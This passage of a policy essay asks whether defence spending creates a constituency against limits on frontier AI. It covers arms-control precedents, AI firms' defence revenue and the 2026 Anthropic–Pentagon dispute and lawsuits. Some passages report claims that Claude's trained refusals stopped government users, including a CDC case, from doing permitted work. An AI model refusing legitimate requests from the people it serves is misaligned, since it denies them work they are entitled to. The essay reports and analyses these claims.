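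Concessions made to win support for a limit can also undermine it. The 1963 treaty was secured by allowing underground testing, which let the laboratories continue most of the work that a fuller ban would have stopped. A limit on frontier AI could be weakened in the same way. Its sponsors might win over defence officials by exempting military systems, as the EU's AI Act does, or by promising more money for defence AI. An exemption would matter little if the sponsors were mainly worried about commercial chatbots. But if they were worried about the most capable models, whoever builds them, the government could end up funding the work that companies had to stop.

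### Industries that sell mainly to civilians

The two bans on whole classes of weapons met much less resistance from business than the permanent war economy thesis would suggest. No large company depended on germ weapons, which the army developed and made itself. The chemical industry could have made money from nerve gas, but very little compared with its $365 billion in sales, and the damage to its reputation could have been large. The industry's change of position between 1925 and 1978 is the best evidence here that the amount of money at stake matters, because it compares the same industry at two times. The comparison is imperfect because Vietnam had also changed what the public thought of the companies.

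Like chemical companies, AI companies have mostly civilian customers, so they might accept, or even support, a ban on some military uses of AI. The comparison doesn't extend to limits on frontier AI itself, because the Chemical Weapons Convention left the industry free to sell almost everything it already sold, while a slowdown or a strict licensing law would restrict AI companies' main product. Software companies with civilian customers fought hard against the American government's restrictions on encryption exports in the 1990s.

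Civilian industries can also resist the verification that makes a ban work. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a proposed one, partly because inspectors might expose companies' trade secrets. Chemical companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only after spending years shaping them. AI developers would probably also want to shape any inspections, because their model designs and training methods are valuable to rivals.

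### Rivalry between states

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and all five are well known because they ended in a vote or announcement. Including limits that nobody managed to propose would make constituencies look stronger.

Domestic bargaining was also only part of each story. Kennedy pushed for a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown how close nuclear war could be. Congress halted nuclear testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Talks on banning chemical weapons dragged on for two decades until the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of gas against Iran gave them momentum. The safeguards may have decided some senators' votes, but they mattered only after relations with a rival, or events abroad, had made a limit possible. Except in 1969, senators were also weighing what the other side would give up, and a purely American law on AI could not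 bring such concessions.

Senate rules also make a treaty easier to block than an ordinary law. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can hold out for a side payment. An ordinary law usually needs 60 votes, so blocking one takes 41. But a president wanted each of these five limits, so they don't show how a limit would fare if the president sided with the companies and officials who stood to lose from it.

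## How much of the AI industry's income comes from defence

The first of the five conditions for the restraint claim is that suppliers depend on income from defence. The chemical industry could accept a ban on poison gas because gas brought it almost no money. The companies that build frontier AI don't depend on defence income either. Some firms that sell AI to armed forces do, but they mostly don't train the most capable models themselves.

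### Counting federal AI contracts

For the Brookings report *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a commercial database for new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743 that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026, of which the Defense Department had signed 1,319. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion in all. The contract ceilings totalled $91.8 billion, and Defense Department contracts made up 98.9 percent of that. The Department of Health and Human Services, the next largest buyer by number of contracts, had 134 with a combined ceiling of $138 million.

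Agencies had obligated about 8 percent of the $91.8 billion total. Over two and a half years, the obligated money comes to a little under $3 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of a defence budget of around $900 billion.

Writers often confuse the money agencies have committed to AI contracts with the most those contracts could pay. A follow-up report, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), reports that obligated funds rose 966 percent, from $355 million to $7.2 billion. A rise from $355 million would be more than 1,900 percent. The percentage fits a starting point of $675 million, the 2024 figure in both their first report and Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The $355 million is the most that the contracts in their 2022 study could have paid. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) reports that the value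 of federal AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion in about a year, but both numbers are ceilings. The money agencies had committed rose from $261 million to $675 million.

The exact growth rate is also unreliable, though spending has clearly grown fast. The 2024 study covered 489 new contracts, but the researchers credit the Defense Department with 657 that year, so the 2024 figures must include older contracts. The 2026 figures seem to cover only new ones.

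A few suppliers hold most of the potential contract value. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the leaders by contract value, while 87 percent of vendors have only one or two contracts. Most of the potential value is in contracts where the government sets the price of each order, so the total depends heavily on orders the government has not placed. In the summer of 2025 the army agreed terms that let it spend up to $10 billion on Palantir's software over ten years, more than twice the combined ceiling of every contract in the 2024 study.

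None of those five leaders trains frontier models. Palantir sells software for combining and analysing data, MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, and the other three mostly supply staff and computer services. Two industry categories, professional services and information, account for 98 percent of the spending. Much of the money therefore goes to organisations that install and adapt AI, several of which depended on federal contracts long before the Pentagon used chatbots. These organisations are the most likely members of a traditional defence constituency, but a rule on how OpenAI trains its next model would affect them only indirectly.

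A keyword search can't find everything. It misses:

- classified contracts;
- AI inside weapons, such as a drone whose contract describes only the aircraft;
- models that the military reaches through a cloud provider or another contractor's software.

It can also overcount, since a large computer services contract may mention AI once in a long list. On balance, the obligated figure is probably too low. The ceiling figure is a poor guide to future spending, which could be higher or lower.

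### From a rounding error to nearly everything

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have provided 0.3 percent of Anthropic's sales at that rate. The agreement was meant to last two years, so the share was probably smaller.

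The share would have been much higher when Anthropic signed. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts the company's revenue a year earlier at $1.4 billion a quarter, and $200 million would have been 3.6 percent of four such quarters. Defence's share of revenue fell tenfold in a year, without any cut by the Pentagon, because other customers were buying so much more.

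Anthropic's own estimates of its defence income come from its 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue tied to the department, and projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work could be at risk. domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* says the company had expected nearly $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026, while National Technology News' *Anthropic sues Pentagon over blacklist that threatens billions in revenue* puts the figure above $500 million. Even $500 million is only 0.7 percent of sales at the third-quarter rate, though it would have been a larger share in March, when the company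 was smaller. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in court, so these estimates are unlikely to be too low.

These figures leave out indirect income. The executives also feared losing between half and all of their revenue from defence contractors and other firms that rely on the department, but the quoted filings give no total for that revenue. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the dispute may put off other customers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

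OpenAI's share is similar. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement would be 0.5 percent of a year's sales. The Pentagon announced the agreement in June 2025 and committed just under $2 million at signing, 1 percent of the ceiling. For Google, $200 million would be 0.05 percent of the 2025 sales of its parent company, Alphabet, which were just over $400 billion.

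Palantir is in the middle. Its revenue was $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 96 percent on the year before (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives $1.168 billion of that as commercial, which leaves 49.5 percent from governments. American government customers provided 41 percent. They include health and immigration agencies as well as the Pentagon, so the American military's share must be lower.

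Palantir is also becoming less dependent on governments. Based on the growth rates, governments provided about 54 percent of its revenue a year earlier. In the third quarter, its American commercial sales passed its American government sales for the first time, as Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*. Its government revenue still grew by about 81 percent in the same year.

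Anduril makes drones, sensors and the software that runs them. Its revenue doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese site 中财网's *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧* (2026). The article lists NATO and the American, British, Dutch and Polish armed forces or defence ministries as customers. Anduril also sells surveillance towers to the American border agency. Nearly all of its income comes from governments, and most of that is military spending.

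Traditional prime contractors sell almost entirely to governments. Lockheed Martin got 73 percent of its 2024 sales from the American government, including 65 percent from the Defense Department, according to the company filing in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Most of the rest came from foreign governments. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported sales of $75 billion in 2025. If the department's share stayed the same, it paid the company about $49 billion that year, roughly 17 times the yearly obligations in the Brookings count of AI contracts.

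| Company | Yearly sales | Share from defence or government |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Just over $400bn | 0.05% if the Pentagon spent the full $200m in a year |
| Anthropic | $67bn at the third-quarter 2026 rate | 0.3% on the same assumption |
| OpenAI | $40bn at the third-quarter 2026 rate | 0.5% on the same assumption |
| Palantir | $9.3bn at the third-quarter 2026 rate | 49.5% from all governments |
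| Lockheed Martin | $75bn | 65% from the Defense Department in 2024 |
| Anduril | $2.2bn | Nearly all from governments, mostly military |

The shares for the first three companies cover only one agreement each. Google and OpenAI have other government business, including cloud services that the military buys without a separate contract for AI. Even if Anthropic's defence income were ten times the figure in the table, it would still be only 3 percent of its sales.

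The share of a company's income that comes from defence is a good guide to whether it would survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but doesn't reliably predict whether it would fight to keep that business. Palantir earns more than $1.1 billion a quarter from governments, which is worth protecting even if its commercial sales are growing faster. A frontier AI company might also think a few hundred million dollars worth protecting. But it would be odd for such a company to oppose a safety law mainly to protect 0.3 percent of its sales when the law would also affect the other 99.7 percent.

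Phenomenal World argues that AI companies want military contracts because their ordinary business isn't profitable enough. This may explain what the companies hope for, but the contracts so far are much too small to help. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The full $200 million would cover less than two days of that loss.

*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the AI race* (Bego, 2026) describes a more plausible route. If investors lose confidence in AI, governments that see the technology as strategic may come under pressure to "keep the market afloat". This resembles Kurth's bail-out imperative, in which the Pentagon gives work to contractors in financial trouble. An AI company could then depend on the government's willingness to rescue it, but its sales figures wouldn't reflect that dependence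 until the rescue came.

### Money asked for and money granted

A constituency for defence spending needs continued funding. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the logistics of supplying forces under attack. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the request for drones and defences against them at $75 billion. Most of that was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, possibly the largest one-year increase of any defence programme or office.

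But the Pentagon asked for most of this money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Its $1.5 trillion request included $350 billion that depended on reconciliation. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* put $102.5 billion of that under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the autonomous warfare group's money was in this part of the request. Puresource News, a much less established outlet, gives the split as $1 billion in the ordinary budget and $53 billion in reconciliation.

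*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that by July 2026, top Republicans on the committees that write spending laws had said another reconciliation bill was not an option. If Congress gave the group only the $1 billion, its budget would still more than quadruple, but it would be about a fiftieth of what the Pentagon wanted.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order and a national security memorandum directing the government to adopt AI faster. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, $67.1 billion of it for defence, but set aside none of it for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey explains that commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and flight hours. The war in Iran had drained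 those accounts, and the navy was already cutting exercises. The war was therefore making it harder for commanders to pay for AI software, although a war should increase demand for defence AI if spending follows threats.

This affects how hard the spending is to cut. Weapons programmes proved hard to cancel once they had production lines, because Congress then had to take work away from particular districts. A commander can stop paying for planning software from a general account without a vote in Congress, and few legislators would hear about it. Meanwhile, the House wanted to authorise $1.7 billion more for selected weapon systems than the Pentagon had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

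Lackey wants Congress to create a separate budget line for AI software. He works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the military, and he acknowledges the commercial interest. His article is a small example of what the thesis predicts, a supplier arguing that the programme it sells to needs protected funding. He also complains that defence technology companies get less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars, although their investors expect returns that mostly depend on government orders.

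Those expectations may create a constituency for defence AI spending before the money arrives. In October 2026 Anduril was worth $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May (Dina 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). That is about 41 times its 2025 revenue. In July, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang 2026) had compared its likely value with that of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, though Lockheed's sales are about 34 times Anduril's. Anduril's shareholders are paying for orders that Congress hasn't yet funded, so they would lose heavily if defence AI spending stopped growing.

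It is too early to estimate *r*, the share of last year's budget that supporters of defence AI could defend once the need had passed, because spending has only risen so far and the need has not passed. The 2026 squeeze suggests that *r* may be lower for software than for drones, but Lackey gives no figures for software that commanders cancelled.

### Rearmament in Europe

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Europe a clearer external reason to spend. Phenomenal World cites a projection of €3.4 trillion in defence spending by EU members up to 2035. The European Commission has urged governments to give at least a tenth of their defence budgets to European AI and quantum computing firms. If they all gave a tenth, and if the projection is a total for the decade, those firms would receive about €340 billion, but the commission can't make governments do this. The European Defence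 Fund itself has committed €800 million to AI, digital and cyber defence projects.

European governments are also investors. Britain plans to add £330 million to its National Security Strategic Investment Fund between 2025 and 2029, and the European Investment Bank has helped set up a €1 billion fund for defence start-ups. This gives governments a second reason to keep buying, because a ministry that has put public money into a start-up will lose some of it if the start-up fails for lack of orders.

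Private investors have followed, though the totals depend on what one counts. Bego reports that venture-backed start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the 2024 total, and that all private defence investment that year exceeded $48 billion. Germany's Helsing, Europe's best-known defence AI company, raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, according to 中财网.

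Europe's defence AI firms are less likely than America's to have civilian income, because Europe has few equivalents of the large American companies that sell chatbots and cloud services. The European constituency for defence AI could therefore depend more on military spending than the American one and still have less influence on frontier AI. Firms that depend on military orders are already outside the AI Act, and their governments buy many of the most capable general-purpose models from American companies. Europe's wish to stop relying on those companies may matter more, because spending on independence is harder to cut when a threat recedes but dependence on foreign suppliers remains.

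### Which places would lose

Legislators defend programmes that employ people in their districts. In the first Brookings study, in 2022, many suppliers of federal AI were small firms near military bases. Large established contractors have since taken over most of the contract value, and many have their headquarters or main offices in the Virginia and Maryland suburbs of Washington. These suburbs have plenty of other employers, although Thorpe lists the Virginia ones as economically reliant districts.

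Hardware offers a better chance of building a local constituency. In January 2025 Anduril chose Pickaway County, Ohio, for a factory that it said would employ more than 4,000 people. The county has about 60,000 residents. If the factory reaches that size, whoever represents the county will have much the same reason to defend Anduril's drones as Robert Leggett had to defend his submarines. But workers can also commute from nearby Columbus, so the county isn't a company town. And the local interest would be in drone orders, which a limit on frontier models wouldn't necessarily affect.

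The United States had 4,011 data centres in March 2026, according to an estimate that Denford and colleagues cite. Every state had at least one, and Virginia had nearly 500. They are spread more widely than most weapons programmes have ever been, which gives every senator some connection to the industry.

Few people work in a data centre once it is running. The Virginia legislature's auditors reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 full-time workers, compared with about 1,500 on site at the height of construction. A town would need many such buildings, or constant construction of new ones, for its jobs to depend on them.

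Taxes are a stronger tie. In the five Virginia localities with the most mature data centre industries, the auditors found that data centres provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Officials in a county that gets nearly a third of its revenue from data centres will worry about anything that might stop construction, including a slowdown in AI. They also answer to voters who dislike the noise, the power lines and the effect on their electricity bills, so local politics can favour data centres or oppose them.

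That kind of reliance is on AI in general, and the military is only one of the customers. Denford and colleagues say that the amount of federal money going into building data centres cannot be worked out. Most of the computing serves civilian users, and county governments have no reason to care whether it is military or civilian. If data centre counties end up helping to block limits on frontier AI, that would be a strong example of a local economic constituency, but it would only weakly support the permanent war economy thesis.

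### What happened with chips

Semiconductors are the closest precedent for a technology with both military and civilian buyers. Bego notes that Silicon Valley began in defence contracting. Early integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one chip, were too expensive for almost anyone except the government. The economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) reports that American companies sold $4 million worth of them in 1962, all for military and space programmes, at an average of $50 each. The main buyers were the programmes for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer.

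By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and sales had reached $312 million. The government's purchases had grown from $4 million to about $115 million, but its share of sales had fallen to 37 percent. Palantir's revenue shows a milder version of this pattern, with government revenue rising quickly but falling as a share of the total.

The military lost much of its influence over chip design as a result. Manufacturers designed chips to suit computer makers, and by the end of the 1970s the Pentagon was worried that its weapons used older chips than civilian products did. In 1980 it started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to get advanced chips into weapons. It spent about $1 billion on the programme over the next decade, but commercial companies kept improving their chips faster. In 1994 William Perry, the defence secretary, told the armed services to use commercial standards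 wherever they could.

The chip companies could still get government money by appealing to national security. In the mid-1980s they were losing to Japanese rivals. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips, and Congress agreed to help pay for Sematech, a research consortium of 14 companies. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies matched it. Because the military was by then a minor customer, the companies had few defence jobs to point to and relied on the danger to the country to make their case. AI companies can make the same argument with even less defence income.

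Sematech's later history doesn't fit the permanent war economy thesis. In 1994 its board decided to stop asking for federal money, and the subsidy ended two years later. Its member companies had recovered and had enough civilian business to do without it. A group that gains from public money but can easily survive without it may not fight hard to keep it.

Frontier AI companies started out less dependent on the military than the chip makers did, since the Pentagon was never their main customer. But a large civilian market doesn't always last. American shipyards once built many merchant ships. After the Reagan administration ended construction subsidies in 1981, commercial orders for large ships almost disappeared, and the big yards came to depend on the navy. Their legislators have defended naval shipbuilding ever since. Anthropic and OpenAI look much more like the chip makers of 1968 than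 like those shipyards, but if a crash took away most of their commercial customers, a few hundred million dollars a year from the Pentagon would become important to them.

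## When an AI company refused the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It could afford to refuse because so little of its income came from the Pentagon. The government responded with penalties that went far beyond the agreement, and the lawsuits that followed made much of the negotiation public.

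### The agreements of 2025

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

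The contracts stayed secret until The Intercept, an American news site, sued to see them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the department. The article also quotes a clause that required them to forecast the risks of future AI models, so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Briefings like these give companies access to the department, which can make a small defence contract worth having.

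In autumn 2025 the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for military staff. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than its commercial ones, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example. The company gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

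Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, intended to make the armed forces "AI-first". Hegseth dismissed "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

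### What they disagreed about

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to deal with, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people from them.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was about who would decide. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

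Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Michael said that at a 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection to it.

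The restrictions were only terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model it had already delivered. If the department had broken the terms, the result would probably have been a legal dispute rather than a failure in battle. A commander would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation, but the Pentagon had a better argument about training. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal could come at a bad moment.

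### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the second as a company they could not do without.

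Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the government's personnel office and the federal housing finance regulator moved to drop Claude within days, though none had been involved in the dispute. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

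The negotiations continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

A supply chain risk is usually the danger that someone has tampered with equipment before the government buys it. Semafor notes that the government usually reserves the label for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei. Anthropic said no American company had publicly received the label before.

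The two laws Hegseth relied on each allowed him to keep a company's products out of certain government systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, which is much less than he had announced on 27 February. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the formal letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
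|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can keep the company out of | National security systems | Information technology used by the department or in contractors' work for it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

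Congress did not vote on either designation. Hegseth sent letters to the relevant committees, so legislators who wanted to defend Anthropic had no bill to amend or vote to trade.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

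In August Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public. Much of her evidence came from the government. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government also later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so they argued instead that the department could not trust Anthropic in particular. Lin found little basis for that, because the company's government customers had praised it for two years.

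The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) saw more reason for the department's distrust. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that the argument over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had given the refusals little weight. The government's recurring example came from the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

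The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, supported the government by arguing more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI and Google.

The two courts could both be right about the designations, because the law that Lin applied requires "an adversary", but they contradict each other about the motive. Katsas wrote that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the penalties.

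The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

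### Who took Anthropic's side

Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Only one brief supported the government. Under the traditional thesis, contractors' associations and retired officers are part of the constituency for defence spending. Here they opposed the Pentagon over its treatment of a supplier, though Anthropic has so far lost in that court.

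Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity, but neither company filed its own there. Both companies had something to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, and they may also have feared being excluded next.

### Replacing Claude

An analyst cited by Semafor expected removing Claude from the military's systems to be "painful", and it took some months. By 1 May the Pentagon had signed contracts to use models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI in classified systems, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the department said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

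*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow that month. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He also said that military users of Maven, Palantir's software for the armed forces, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed missing features in GenAI.mil more than the choice of model.

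The department was therefore less locked in to Anthropic than it appeared in February. As happened with the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, an important supplier lost its place but the spending continued. The dispute may even have given more companies a stake in defence AI, because several now have the classified work that used to depend on one.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order should mean that every company signing an AI contract since then has accepted "any lawful use". The public can check little of this, because The Intercept is still waiting for the classified-network contracts of companies other than OpenAI.

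The terms of OpenAI's contract are in dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended version of the 2025 agreement contained a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number. OpenAI says the version with the clause was an early draft, and that it rejected the wording and the department removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

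Whichever account is right, the department wanted a model that rarely refused its requests. If OpenAI is telling the truth, a supplier could still turn down a term in private and keep its contract. Anthropic had publicly turned down a different term.

In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI said it had secured "safety theater". But he was writing about his main competitor on the day it made a deal with the Pentagon, a customer he had just lost.

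### Pressure beyond the contract

Anthropic told Lin's court that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if all the government's measures took full effect. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the July 2025 agreement. The Pentagon can do this much damage because its contractors are also Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

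The billions are Anthropic's own forecast, made for a lawsuit, and they assume restrictions that Lin has since blocked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes them as business that Anthropic says it has already lost, which goes further than the figures in Lin's order. Amodei had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Each statement suited its audience, but both could be true, because Amodei was describing the formal letter and the forecast covered the wider ban.

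Anthropic kept growing, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The publicity may have helped, since Booth reports that Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the penalties, and Lin's injunction protected it from most of them after the first month. But its growth shows that a frontier AI company can lose its Pentagon work and do well, whereas Lockheed Martin could not, because it makes most of its sales to the department.

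Most versions of the permanent war economy thesis describe suppliers influencing the state, but here the state used its buying power to influence a supplier. Melman's version fits the case best, because he saw the Pentagon as a head office that gives orders to its contractors. But the contractors he described obeyed because they needed the money, whereas Anthropic was able to refuse.

### Learning not to object

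A more pessimistic reading is that the penalties were aimed partly at other companies. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a smaller supplier that depends on defence contracts would see what happened and not ask for limits. Few further disputes would follow, and it would be hard to tell whether suppliers agreed with the Pentagon's terms or were afraid to question them.

There is some evidence for this. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. One of them later criticised the appeals court's decision, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling makes contractors' position more uncertain. These groups represent companies that sell to the government, so they would want stronger protection from it. OpenAI's claim to have rejected the "minimal refusal rates" clause suggests that suppliers can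 still negotiate, at least quietly.

The courts disagree about the government's motive, and the answer affects whether defence contractors can safely campaign for AI regulation. If the government punished Anthropic for its public statements, a company that sells to the Pentagon also takes a risk when it argues for AI safety laws. Amodei's internal memo blamed the company's treatment partly on its support for regulation. If Katsas is right, companies risk their defence work only by refusing contract terms, not by campaigning for regulation.

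One case cannot show how common this pressure is. The dispute took place during a war, under a president who personally attacked the company, and the company's founders say they started it to build AI safely. We know about the dispute because the negotiations failed in public. Disputes that ended quietly, with either side giving way, would not have left a court record.

### Limits on use and limits on development

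Anthropic was trying to limit how the Pentagon used Claude. It was not offering to stop developing more capable models, and its terms would have let the Pentagon buy them for almost every other use. The dispute did not involve a slowdown, an export restriction or a law regulating AI. The case therefore shows that defence officials will fight a limit on their own conduct, but it leaves open whether they would fight a limit on what companies may build.

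The limits that succeeded in the past also came from elected officials. President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and the Senate approved the chemical weapons ban. Anthropic was a private supplier setting a condition for an elected government, and some people who would welcome a law against autonomous weapons might still object to a company making that decision.

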